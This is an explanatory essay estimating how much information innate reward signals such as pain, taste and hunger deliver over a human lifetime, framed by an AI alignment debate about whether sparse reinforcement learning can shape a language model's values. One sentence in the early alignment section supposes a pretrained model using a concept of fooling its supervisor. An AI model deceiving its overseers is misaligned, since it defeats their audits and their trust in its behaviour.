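# How much information innate reward signals deliver over a human lifetime

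## What is being counted: innate signals, bits and the claim that reward is sparse

An innate signal is a good-or-bad signal from circuitry that the body builds without having to learn what to respond to. Pain is the clearest example, and sweet taste is another. A newborn finds a pinprick bad and sugar water good without having learned to. Relief from hunger is also an innate signal, and the sight of a smile may produce one, though that is harder to establish. The innate reward function is the rule by which inborn circuitry turns the state of the body and its senses into these signals. The reward stream is the sequence of these signals that a person receives between birth and death.

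Some of the interest in how much information human reward signals carry comes from people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Several of them treat childhood as evidence about how AI systems will turn out. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the lifetime total. Anyone estimating it has to first define a "bit of reward", which can mean at least four different quantities, and then work from the parts that physiologists and psychologists have measured.

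### From childhood to language models

Developers train a language model, a program that produces text, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes whatever led to a good score more likely. The score is often a single pass or fail at the end of a complete attempt, called an episode, which can run to thousands of tokens. That is very little feedback for so much output, which raises the question of whether it could instil anything as intricate as decent values.

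Optimists answer by pointing to children. Inborn reward circuitry looks small. Steven Byrnes, who researches how innate drives work in the brain, estimates in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that the part behind compassion and related feelings amounts to probably hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program). People learn far more than this over a lifetime, from a native language to the layout of a town, yet they end up with familiar values. *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a post whose author no longer endorses that version of it, cites how reliably almost everyone develops empathy for friends, parental feeling and a desire for revenge when wronged. Quintin Pope adds in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that human value formation is not that complex and does not rest on principles very different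 from those of deep learning, the method behind current AI. So a small inborn rule seems to be enough to produce these values in a learner that picks up most of its knowledge by other means.

The second half of the argument applies this to machines. A pretrained model has already absorbed a great deal of human writing, so *Success without dignity* suggests that it might hold well-developed humanlike concepts, including the concept of doing what a supervisor is hoping for, in the ordinary sense of those words. A relatively small amount of reinforcement learning might then be enough to orient the model, since the reward would only have to pick out a concept the model already had. The essay concedes that the model would also have the concept of fooling the supervisor, but offers the hope that basic audits would make deception difficult and that deceiving would clash with other habits the model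 had learned.

Some bits matter more than others, which also helps the optimists' case. A commenter on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* grants that almost all the information in a language model comes from pretraining, but argues that reinforcement learning may mostly change higher-level things such as goals, dispositions and general reasoning, which might take very little information to write down. The commenter compares a complete reinforcement-learning script, which fits in about 500 lines of Python, with the endless list of facts like Paris being in France. This is a conjecture about where the bits go inside a model, and the commenter calls it a simplification. Still, it seems right that a small number of bits can have a large influence, which a count of bits would miss.

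In the essay that Byrnes was answering, Pope and his co-author Nora Belrose wrote that for AIs "we are the innate reward system", meaning that developers play the role that inborn circuitry plays in a child. Byrnes replied that he was not quite sure what the sentence meant, even for language models. He accepts that human drives are simple compared with a large trained network, but doubts that their simplicity is useful while nobody can write them down.

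### The step from a small rule to a sparse stream

The argument so far has a gap, because it draws a conclusion about the amount of reward in machines from evidence about the size of the circuitry in people. A small circuit can send a great many signals, just as a simple smoke alarm can go off often.

The idea that reward is sparse comes from machine learning, where it is often accurate. Yann LeCun (2022), a pioneer of deep learning, compared the main ways of training a machine by the information in each training sample. In pure reinforcement learning, the machine predicts a reward, a single number "given once in a while", and gets a few bits for some samples. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, and the machine gets 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. In self-supervised learning, the machine predicts one part of its input from another, such as future frames of a video from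 earlier ones, and gets millions of bits per sample. LeCun drew the three as parts of a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry.

The challenge to the optimists' argument is that the cherry may not describe a human being. A person has pain endings over the whole skin and in many inner organs. There are also signals for thirst, cold, a full bladder, a shortage of air and the taste of whatever is in the mouth, and many of them run at once for hours. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out roughly like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning. A steering subsystem that sets priorities from moment to moment is very different from a pass or fail at the end of a long task. Byrnes also proposes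 an "Approval Reward", the basis for all of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. If inborn circuits do respond to the approval of others, ordinary company might supply reward for much of the day.

If the challenge succeeds, childhood would show that a lot of reward can steer a large learner. That is less surprising, and it would give much weaker support to the hope that a little reward is enough.

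Pope and Belrose describe adults shaping children with role models and with rewards and punishments fitted to the children's inborn drives. Byrnes leans towards a different account, in which the drives themselves make children want to fit in and imitate. The two accounts overlap when counting bits, because parental discipline also works through innate reward signals. A parent's biscuit works through sweet taste and a parent's smack works through pain, so both belong in the total. By contrast, a child who imitates an older sister's way of speaking gets nearly all the detail from watching and listening, and at most a little encouragement from reward.

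### Reward, prediction and learned value

When a boy tells a joke, his family laughs, and he tells the same joke the next day, he is showing reinforcement learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) of a theory by Pope and Alex Turner, gives a similar example. A person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to spend time with that friend. This last step is called credit assignment. The learner can't tell from the smile alone which thought deserves the credit. It could have been the joke, the timing, or the decision to leave the house, and the learner has to work that out from other knowledge or from many repetitions.

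Pretraining is more like listening to the radio for years and eventually being able to finish most of the songs. Nobody praises the listener for guessing correctly, but each word of a song shows whether the listener's guess was right. People plausibly learn a good deal about the physical world this way, for example by expecting a cup to fall and then watching it fall.

Most of what adults call good or bad is learned value, which is the brain's estimate of future reward. The jingle of an ice-cream van delights a child only because the child has learned that ice cream follows, so a count of innate signals includes the taste of sugar but not the jingle. Byrnes draws a similar distinction for laughter. He thinks the innate drive involves hormone levels and poorly studied signalling pathways in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and is very different from an adult's sense of humour.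 He argues that the reward models developers build from people's ratings capture adult preferences, such as that sense of humour, rather than innate drives.

In the chess program AlphaZero, the reward function and the learned value are unusually easy to tell apart. The reward function is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, which fits on one line. The learned value is the program's judgement of whether a position is promising, and storing it takes a large neural network.

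Learned values still affect the count, because they change what comes as a surprise. The standard measure of this surprise is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the change in learned value. Suppose an ice cream is worth 5 units to the child. When the jingle starts, she has received nothing yet, but the expected amount rises from 0 to 5, so the error is +5. When she eats the ice cream, she receives 5 and the expected amount falls from 5 to 0, so the error is 0. If the van has sold out, she receives nothing and the expected amount still falls from 5 to 0, so the error is −5. (These sums ignore the slight discount a fuller version would apply for the short delay.) Many dopamine neurons signal something close to this quantity.

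### Bits and surprise

One bit is the information needed to tell which of two equally likely alternatives is true, such as which hand holds a coin. Each doubling of the number of alternatives adds one bit. The suit of a card drawn from a full pack therefore carries 2 bits, and identifying one name among 32 equally likely ones takes five yes-or-no questions, or 5 bits.

When the alternatives are not equally likely, the rarer outcome is worth more. An outcome with probability p carries −log2 p bits, so something that happens one time in a hundred carries about 6.6 bits when it happens. Averaging over both outcomes of a yes-or-no event gives its entropy:

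H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

At p = 0.5 this equals 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no event can carry. At p = 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, at p = 0.01 it is 0.08, and at p = 0.001 about 0.011. At p = 1 it is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and the second term has zero weight. A reward that the learner predicts with complete confidence therefore carries no information. The learner may enjoy it intensely and work hard to get it, but its arrival eliminates none of the remaining possibilities. The formula also shows why the sold-out van matters so much, since the failure of a near-certain reward to arrive is a rare event and so carries many bits.

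The probability in the formula must be the learner's own, given everything it has noticed so far. A stranger watching the child would still find the ice cream informative long after the child had come to expect it. If the learner's probabilities are wrong, its average surprise is higher than the entropy of the event, and the excess measures how wrong they are. Partly for this reason, a mouthful of food probably surprises a baby more than it will surprise the same person at forty.

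Any rate needs a length of time to multiply. Eighty years at 16 waking hours a day comes to about 1.7 billion seconds. The figure is a convention, since infants sleep much more than eight hours and pain can wake anyone, but errors of that size hardly matter next to the other uncertainties. A channel that delivered one fresh bit in every waking second would deliver 1.7 billion bits in a lifetime, or roughly 210 megabytes. One bit a day would come to about 29,000 bits. Even a signal that fires in only one second out of a thousand, quite unpredictably, adds up to some 19 million bits, because each silent second also carries a sliver of information. (One online commenter has guessed that the brain gets about 3 bits of reward feedback a second.)

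### Four quantities under one name

"Bits of reward" can mean the description length of the innate reward function, which is the number of bits needed to write the function down. Byrnes's figure of hundreds of lines is an estimate of this length for one part of the function. Description length depends on the language used and on how much the reader already knows. For example, "pain is bad" is short only because the word "pain" stands for a great deal of anatomy.

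The phrase can also mean channel capacity, the most information a nerve or group of neurons could carry per second, whether or not the body ever uses it. A telephone line, for example, has the same capacity when nobody is speaking.

Event information is the entropy of the reward stream given what the learner already predicts. It measures, in bits, how surprising the rewards are. The formula above computes this quantity, which best matches the ordinary idea of how informative a signal is.

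Only some of that information is absorbed, meaning that it lastingly changes behaviour or, in a machine, the numerical weights of the model. Memory capacity limits how much can be absorbed. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates this limit for GPT-4. It assumes that the model has about 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3×10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. The model could therefore have kept at most about 3 bits per token on average, however informative the text was.

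A toy example shows how much the four can differ. A creature has one innate rule, "sweet is good", and its circuit sends either "good" or nothing at every bite for 80 years. It takes 300 bites a day, or about 8.8 million in total, and half of them are sweet. Its nerve can switch on or off ten times a second, and the creature ends up keeping only a one-bit verdict, good or not, on each of 1,000 foods.

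| Meaning | Calculation for the toy rule | Lifetime bits |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 13 characters at 8 bits each | about 100 |
| Channel capacity | 10 bits a second for 1.7 billion seconds | about 17 billion |
| Event information, no idea what is coming | 1 bit for each of 8.8 million bites | about 8.8 million |
| Event information, 99% sure before each bite | 0.08 bits for each of 8.8 million bites | about 700,000 |
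| Absorbed information | 1 bit for each of 1,000 foods | at most 1,000 |

The inputs are all invented and debatable, but the example shows how widely the figures can differ. For one creature with one rule, the largest is more than a hundred million times the smallest. Someone who called its reward "about 100 bits" and someone who called it "17 billion bits" could both be correct. If the creature moved to a place where every food was sweet, its circuit would fire at twice as many bites, but the event information would drop towards zero.

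Over a lifetime, event information cannot exceed channel capacity, and absorbed information cannot exceed event information. Description length has no fixed place in this order. For example, a long rule about a predator would add almost nothing to the stream of a person who never met one.

Event information also depends on when the learner's prediction is taken. Before the bite, the creature may be unsure whether the berry is sweet. Once it has sensed the sweetness, a creature that knows its own reward rule can work out that "good" will follow, so the reward adds nothing to the taste. If the senses report everything the rule depends on, the rule and the sensations together determine every reward. By this stricter measure, all the rewards of a lifetime can then add little more than the description length of the rule, which would support the optimists. But the senses often leave something out.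 A person may notice low blood sugar or an inflamed organ mainly *as* a bad feeling. Taking the prediction just before the event is the more natural choice for estimating how much information rewards bring, although part of that information is about the berry and would have arrived through taste anyway.

### How finely people grade a single sensation

Innate signals vary in strength, so counting them only as on or off can understate the information they carry. In the first half of the 1950s, several psychologists measured something close to the information that strength adds. In their experiments on absolute judgement, a person heard, tasted or felt one stimulus at a time and had to say which of a known set it was. The experimenters compared the answers with the stimuli to compute how many bits of information the answers carried about the stimuli.

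Pollack tested how well listeners could identify tones by pitch. They made no mistakes with two or three tones and few with four. As the number of tones rose towards 14, which would give a perfect listener 3.8 bits, mistakes became more frequent and the information they transmitted levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones without error. Garner found 2.3 bits for loudness. Beebe-Center, Rogers and O'Connell gave people salt solutions in up to 17 concentrations and found 1.9 bits, or about four levels of saltiness. Geldard found that good observers could identify about four intensities of vibration on the skin of the chest. The average across all the single dimensions that psychologists had tested by the middle of the decade was 2.6 bits, with a range of 1.6 to 3.9.

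Judging a stimulus on several dimensions at once yields less information than the sum of what each dimension yields alone. When people had to judge both the saltiness and the sweetness of a solution, the total rose only from 1.9 to 2.3 bits. Tones that varied in six ways at once conveyed 7.2 bits, or about 150 distinguishable sounds, which is well short of six times the figure for one dimension. So 2 to 3 bits is a reasonable allowance for the strength of one pain or one taste, and each further quality of the same sensation should add less than that.

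The experiments measured deliberate naming, and a reward circuit might grade its inputs more finely or more coarsely than a person can report. They also give bits per judgement but not bits per second, because the subjects could take as long as they liked. A fresh judgement worth 2.6 bits every waking second would add up to about 4.4 billion bits over a lifetime. Real sensations deliver far less, because a sensation such as toothache changes little from one second to the next.

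## How much information pain delivers

Someone who stubs a toe usually feels a sharp pain almost at once and a duller ache about a second later. The two pains come from different nerve fibres, both belonging to nociceptors, the sensory neurons that turn intense pressure, heat or chemical irritation into electrical pulses. A-delta fibres, which carry the signal for the sharp pain, have a thin insulating sheath and conduct pulses at roughly 5 to 30 metres a second. C fibres, which carry the signal for the ache, have no sheath and conduct them at about one metre a second, so their pulses take around a second to travel up an adult's leg.

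Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, at the back of the spinal cord. The 2025 review *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes the dorsal horn's output as a balance between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Several tracts carry that output in parallel to the brainstem and other parts of the brain. Seymour's 2019 article *Pain*, in the journal *Neuron*, traces the fastest reactions to circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem, which start a defensive movement within a few hundred milliseconds. Other branches reach the amygdala and the striatum, deep in the brain, which learn what tends to come before pain and what makes it stop.

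Seymour distinguishes pain from nociception, the sensing of possible damage, and defines pain as the reinforcement signal the brain computes from nociception. Only pain in this sense is an innate signal as defined earlier. A reflex can pull a hand back from a pin before any circuit has marked the pin as bad.

### A ceiling for the nerves

If the body has a million nociceptors, and each can independently send or withhold a pulse every tenth of a second, their fibres have a rough channel capacity of 10 million bits a second. That is about 17 million billion bits over the 1.7 billion waking seconds of a lifetime. The number of nociceptors and the pulse rate are both round guesses, and the total is proportional to each. A-delta fibres can fire faster than ten times a second, and the exact timing of pulses might carry more information.

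Assuming that the fibres are independent inflates the total, probably by more than either guess does. Fibres under the same bruise tend to fire together, and the dorsal horn merges much of what they send. The total also depends on where along the route one measures. If the brain reduced these signals to a single number for how bad things are, graded about as finely as people grade a tone (2.6 bits) and updated ten times a second, that number would carry at most 26 bits a second, or 44 billion bits over a lifetime. This is nearly 400,000 times less than the figure for the fibres. Seymour thinks that different learning systems in the brain need not use exactly the same reinforcement signal, so there may be several such numbers, but even a handful would carry far less than the figure for the fibres.

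Pain must actually deliver far less information than either ceiling, because most people are in little or no pain for most of the day.

### Counting bumps and scrapes

Von Baeyer and colleagues (1998) watched 50 children in day care for about 2.24 hours each and recorded a median of 0.31 painful incidents per child per hour, or roughly one every three hours. In *'Booboos'*, Fearon, McGrath and Achat (1996) used a checklist to record bumps, cuts and scrapes among day-care children aged 28 to 81 months. They found no difference by age or sex in how often the incidents happened or how bad they were.

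Toddlers at play get hurt more often. *Boo-boos as the building blocks of pain expression* (2018) reports on 52 children aged 12 to 32 months who each attended, with a parent, one of three two-hour parties at an indoor play centre with a climbing wall, a rope ladder and a spiral slide. Trained observers recorded 101 incidents in 99.5 hours of observation, or 1.02 per child per hour. Each child had between zero and seven incidents, and 81% had at least one. Toddlers probably get more bumps on climbing equipment than during an ordinary afternoon at home, so this rate is likely too high for a whole day.

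The observers counted any bodily contact that would have caused them at least momentary discomfort in the child's place, or that made the child distressed, angry or protective of the spot. This definition is so generous that the observers rated 19% of the toddlers' incidents as involving no hurt at all and another 51% at the lowest level above that. Fearon and colleagues reported that the children who had incidents most often also reacted most strongly, and suggested that repeated pain might make children more sensitive. But if observers used the same definition there, children who cried easily would also have had more incidents counted, because any contact that made a child cry qualified.

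We can convert the rate of painful incidents into bits by dividing the day into seconds and calculating the entropy of whether an incident begins in each one. At 0.31 incidents an hour, the probability is about 0.000086 per second, which gives 0.0013 bits per second, or 4.6 bits an hour. Each incident therefore accounts for about 15 bits, nearly all from its timing, since it could have begun in any of more than 11,000 seconds. A young child awake for 12 hours a day would have about 1,360 incidents a year, delivering about 20,000 bits.

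The choice of one second is partly arbitrary. Counting in whole minutes would reduce the information to 9 bits per incident, or about 12,000 bits a year. A second seems better for learning, because a child who bumps her head needs to know which movement caused it, and she makes many movements in a minute.

### What the yearly figure omits and overstates

The figure of 20,000 bits a year doesn't include the severity or location of the pain. Observers gave the toddlers mostly low severity ratings, so the entropy of the ratings adds only about 1.7 bits per incident. Location could add another 6.6 bits if a child can tell apart 100 places on the body and each is equally likely to get hurt. Location is information about the injury rather than about how bad it feels, but it helps the child work out what went wrong. With both included, an incident carries about 23 bits and a year of incidents about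 32,000.

None of these studies counted mild discomfort, such as a tight shoe, a stiff neck or a leg folded in one position for too long, and this could easily be the largest omission. If a small unexpected twinge made a child shift position every ten minutes, the twinges would carry about 64 bits an hour, or 280,000 bits a year, which is 14 times as much as the bumps. The rate is invented, but it does not seem absurd given how much children fidget during a long meal.

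On the other hand, the calculation overstates the yield by assuming that the child knows only how often pain happens on average. Suppose she can recognise the riskiest tenth of her waking time, when she is climbing or running, and that nine-tenths of her incidents happen then. The yield falls only from 15 bits per incident to about 12.4, because she still can't predict exactly when a bump will happen.

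A warning just before the pain makes much more difference. *Pain: A Statistical Account* points out that other sensations, such as the sight of the floor or the feeling of losing balance, always come before the nociceptive ones. The rate at which infants fall gives an estimate of how much surprise is left after such a warning. Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, recorded an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour among 12- to 19-month-olds at free play. If every painful incident among the toddlers at the play centre had been a fall, and they had fallen as often as these infants did, about one fall in 17 would have hurt. A child who already knows that she is falling would then learn only whether this fall hurts, which is about a third of a bit per fall. This lowers the total from 13.5 bits an hour to 5.6. The estimate is only an illustration, because the two groups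 differed in age and setting.

| Assumption | Incidents an hour | Bits per incident | Bits an hour | Bits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-care median, timed to the second | 0.31 | 15 | 4.6 | 20,000 |
| The same, timed to the minute | 0.31 | 9 | 2.8 | 12,000 |
| The same, with severity and place | 0.31 | 23 | 7.2 | 32,000 |
| The same, with risky periods known | 0.31 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 17,000 |
| Toddlers at a play centre | 1.02 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 59,000 |
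| The same, once the child knows she is falling | 1.02 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 24,000 |
| An invented twinge every ten minutes | 6 | 10.7 | 64 | 280,000 |

(All rows assume 12 waking hours a day. The third and fourth rows are timed to the second, like the first.)

These observations stop before the age of seven, and extending them to adults takes guesswork. An adult who suffers one sudden, unexpected knock in each 16-hour waking day would get about 17 bits from it, or 6,300 bits a year. Adults also have aches that last for weeks. If back pain changed unpredictably every waking hour and the person could grade it to 2.6 bits each time, it would deliver as much as 15,000 bits a year. The true figure would be lower because back pain changes slowly.

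### Mistakes that hardly hurt

Falling is the most obvious mistake in learning to walk, so a penalty for every fall would provide a lot of feedback. The infants that Adolph and colleagues observed fell about once every 139 steps. At that rate, a signal that marked whether each step ended in a fall would carry about 145 bits an hour, more than ten times what painful incidents supplied at the play centre.

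But most falls do not seem to work as penalties. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier video observations in which infants rarely cried after a fall and were playing again within two seconds. They moved about as much after falling as before, and did not avoid the objects or places involved. One reason is that infants are short, light and slow, so a fall involves about one-eighteenth of the energy it would at adult size and walking speed. Fewer than one fall in ten led to fussing from the infant or concern from an adult, and only about 3% of infants ever have a fall that needs medical attention.

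Ossmy and colleagues then tested whether a larger penalty for falling would help. They combined the walking paths of 75 infants into five training courses and had a simulated two-legged robot learn to follow them. The robot could already walk very slowly, and training adjusted 24 settings of its gait, such as step size and how high it lifted its feet. The penalty ranged from zero to 100 times the standard value. Across 12,500 simulations, robots with no penalty walked farthest and improved most, and those with the largest penalty did worst. The advantage of low penalties was greater on courses the robot had not trained on.

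This shows that an explicit penalty can be unnecessary, but the robot still got feedback about falls. It earned reward for covering distance quickly, so the time it lost by falling lowered its score. Infants may get similar feedback, because falling delays them in reaching a toy they want. Ossmy and colleagues suggest that mild penalties help infants mainly by keeping them motivated to practise. The simulation could not test this, because the robot kept walking its course however severe the penalty was.

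Infants can learn from falls that barely hurt. After falling repeatedly into a distinctive-looking pit of soft foam, they touched it more before crossing, hesitated for longer, and avoided it or found another way across. A count of painful incidents therefore misses much of what children learn from their mistakes, but including every mistake would greatly overstate how much innate punishment they receive.

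### Pain as a teaching signal

If pain arrives so rarely, it must be useful mainly because it changes behavior between injuries. Seymour gives the example of a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling away limits the burn, but the child benefits more from not touching stoves afterward. Seymour argues that pain's role as a learning signal drove the evolution of the pain system.

Pain, like a friend's smile, poses a credit-assignment problem because the brain must work out which action led to it. If pain follows a sequence of five actions, each equally likely to be the mistake, identifying the mistake takes another 2.3 bits. In Seymour's account, the brain learns to estimate how much pain each situation or action leads to, and solves the problem using errors in these predictions. Over repeated experience, the errors shift the warning back from the injury to the earliest event that reliably predicts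 it. Systems that assign a value to each situation or action work alongside a slower system that models the world and can learn from instructions or from watching someone else get burned.

The same injury can hurt very differently on different occasions. Seymour argues that this variation is often a form of tuning, though many people take it as evidence that pain is imprecise. The brain can turn incoming signals up or down through a pathway that runs from the brainstem to the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. According to the theory, a brief pain should feel stronger when people are uncertain about its cause, will have chances to use what they learn and can do something about the pain. A lasting pain should instead weaken when relief is uncertain and controllable, because people then need to learn what brings relief.

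Seymour acknowledges that the evidence for this is mixed, partly because gaining control over a pain usually also makes it less uncertain. *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface* offers some support. Participants controlled pain using a system that adapted to their brain activity, and the pain they perceived rose with uncertainty. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* contrasts Seymour's view with a more intuitive one, that losing control worsens pain by making the whole situation more unpleasant.

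Even if the theory is right, when the brain amplifies a pain because it is already uncertain, the extra strength contains no new information about the world. It may still make what is learned last longer, which would raise the absorbed information while leaving the event information about the same. Learning can also reverse the effect of a pain. Seymour cites old conditioning experiments in which a painful stimulus reliably came before food. After training, the stimulus no longer produced any defensive reaction, only signs of expecting food. The circuit that first marks an injury as bad may be inborn, but the signal that reaches the rest of the brain depends partly on experience.

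Learning to avoid pain also reduces the information a person gets from it. A child who has learned to avoid stoves gets no more burns from them, and so no more evidence about them. A low rate of painful events in adulthood may therefore partly reflect how well people learned from earlier pain. Usually this loss of information does no harm, but *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) describes a hypothesis that it contributes to chronic pain. A person who keeps protecting an injured back may never make the movements that would show it has healed, and so keeps believing it is injured.

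### Growing up without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. In one form, both copies of the gene for a sodium channel that nociceptors depend on are defective. People with this form usually have normal intelligence and can feel touch, although many have no sense of smell. As children they may bite through their tongues and lips, burn themselves or walk on broken bones, and repeated injuries can ruin their joints. They can understand a parent's warning about stoves, but explanations evidently do not fully replace a signal that arrives at the moment of damage and is hard to ignore.

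Losing pain can therefore cripple a person, even though the pain from bumps might provide only about 20,000 bits a year. But the harm is mostly physical. People with this form of the condition still learn to speak, form attachments and understand the world around them, which suggests that the information from pain is vital for learning a fairly narrow set of things. So pain is good evidence that a small amount of reward can have large effects, but much weaker evidence that it can shape a person's values as a whole.

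*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) simulated how a coarse pain signal might protect a joint. Each of 2,000 floor layers had a knee that wore out at its own unknown rate, and the best-paid work wore it fastest. Those who always worked at full effort lasted until age 55.2 on average. Those who felt pain, remembered which tasks had caused it and switched to others lasted until 59.6 and produced more over their careers. About 69% of them gained working years and none lost any. Memory accounted for most of the benefit. Workers who forgot the pain after a day gained only one of the 4.4 extra years, because they returned to the harmful work as soon as the pain stopped. The memory recorded only where the pain had been and how strong it was.

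These figures depend on the design of the simulation, including a spread of wear rates that Maass chose rather than measured. The benefit also shrank when the simulated worker had less left to learn. An agent that had already learned a general schedule for sparing its knees, by training across many bodies, gained only 0.65 years from feeling pain and produced slightly less. Maass concludes that a pain channel is worth having only when a threat is hard for the individual to predict, easy to avoid and very harmful to ignore. For example, a hot stove meets these conditions for a child who has never touched one.

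## Taste, hunger and signals from inside the body

Most people feel no pain for most of the day, but they eat and drink every day and always need food, water and warmth. If human reward is dense after all, taste, hunger and other signals from inside the body are a likely source.

### What a mouthful adds

People taste five basic qualities: sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami, the savoury taste of meat broth. A newborn relaxes and sucks when given a drop of sugar water, and grimaces at something bitter or sour. Babies react little to salt until they are about four months old.

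The book chapter *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* (2011) argues instead that evolution produced no dedicated receptors for reward, so animals have to learn what rewarding things look, smell and taste like. This is hard to reconcile with newborns liking sugar the first time they taste it. The argument is more convincing for whole foods, since a child isn't born knowing that a coconut is worth opening.

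Inborn likings also depend on how strong the taste is. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that rats drank more of a weak salt solution than of water, but avoided a 2% solution. A single day of drinking salt solution changed the rats' appetite for salt, while a day of dehydration or salty food did not. So a taste preference that looks innate may be partly learned.

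The tongue could in principle send far more information than the eater uses. If 5,000 taste buds could each send or withhold a pulse ten times a second, together they could carry 50,000 bits a second. But people who judged saltiness and sweetness together in laboratory tests conveyed only 2.3 bits per judgment, which seems a reasonable estimate for how good or bad one mouthful tastes. At 300 bites and sips a day, which is a guess, taste would deliver 690 bits a day, or about 20 million over 80 years.

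This assumes that every mouthful is a complete surprise, but very few are. Most of the information in a bumped head came from its timing, whereas the timing of a mouthful provides almost none because the eater decides when to take it. Sight and smell also help the eater predict the taste, and each spoonful of a soup tastes much like the one before.

Suppose 15 of the 300 mouthfuls are the first of some dish or drink, and one in nine of these is unexpectedly good or bad. Each first mouthful then carries about half a bit. If the eater is 99% sure what to expect from each of the other 285, those carry 0.08 bits each. The total falls to about 30 bits a day, or 11,000 a year and 890,000 over a lifetime. Young children should get more information per mouthful, because more of their food is new.

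### Signals from the organs and the blood

Interoception is the sensing of the body's own state. Much of it depends on the two vagus nerves, which connect the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut. Most of their fibres carry signals towards the brain. If about 100,000 sensory fibres each carry the same ten on-or-off pulses a second, their capacity is a million bits a second, a tenth of the figure for the pain fibres. Like that figure, this one is inflated because neighbouring fibres respond to the same events. Much of the traffic is also routine, such as signals from the lungs stretching with each breath, and never feels good or bad.

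Other signals are hormones carried in the blood. Part of the hypothalamus responds to leptin, which reflects the body's fat stores; insulin, which reflects its carbohydrate; and ghrelin, which rises with hunger. Ghrelin excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. Levels of these hormones change over minutes or hours, so a circuit that measured them every second would mostly get the same reading.

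The activity of the neurons that drive hunger and thirst can change faster than the body's needs. In mice, hunger neurons in the hypothalamus quieten within seconds of the animal finding food, before it has digested anything. Thirst neurons respond similarly once a mouse starts drinking. Their activity seems to include a prediction of what the meal or drink will do, which makes its later effects less surprising.

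Breathlessness is among the strongest of these signals. When a person holds her breath, carbon dioxide builds up in her blood, and the urge to breathe usually becomes hard to bear within a minute or two. Because she expects this, the feeling carries little information, however unpleasant it is. The same is true of a full bladder on a long drive.

Nausea is rarer and harder to foresee. Someone who feels sick without warning once a month gets about 10 bits from each bout, or roughly 120 bits a year, if timing is measured to the nearest hour. One bad oyster can still put a person off oysters for years, because the brain has an inborn tendency to attribute sickness to something eaten, especially something new, even when hours have passed. Much of the credit assignment is therefore done before the person gets sick.

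### Reward as a return towards balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a single rule that could turn all these measurements into reward. They describe the state of the body at time t as a point H_t, with one coordinate for each quantity the body regulates, such as temperature, glucose or water. Each quantity has a set point, h*, which is its ideal value. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

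D(H_t) = (Σ |h*_i − h_i,t|^n)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the regulated quantities. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H_t) − D(H_t+1)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. When n > m > 1, a large shortage raises the drive disproportionately more than a small one.

For example, a woman who is short of 500 millilitres of water might drink it in 200-millilitre glasses. With n = 4, m = 2 and water measured in units of 100 millilitres, her drive is the square of her shortage, provided nothing else is out of balance.

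| Glass | Water balance before | Water balance after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5 | −3 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Second | −3 | −1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Third | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | +1 | +3 | 1 | 9 | −8 |

The reward from the same glass of water falls from 16 to 8 to zero, and finally becomes a punishment. If the woman were also 5 units short of food, the first glass would lower her drive from 35.4 to 26.6, a reward of only 8.8. Animal experiments show the same pattern: one strong need reduces the value of rewards that satisfy other needs. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

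*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a related effect called alliesthesia, in which the pleasure of a sensation depends on the body's need. Warmth, for example, is more pleasant to someone who is cold than to someone who is hot. The innate reward function must therefore take the body's state as an input, since a fixed table of good and bad sensations could not produce this effect.

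### Rewards from the mouth and the gut

A drink takes many minutes to correct a shortage of water, but dopamine neurons respond immediately to unexpected food or drink. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses taste and texture to estimate how much a mouthful will help the body, and computes the reward from this estimate. On this account, a sweetener with no calories is rewarding because its taste makes the brain overestimate its benefit.

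They support this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals soon switched to it and pecked until they had drunk enough. For the other group, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and the animals never switched to it. When other groups got water by both routes in different proportions, they all stopped after the same total amount. So the water had to pass through the mouth to be rewarding, but either route could satisfy thirst.

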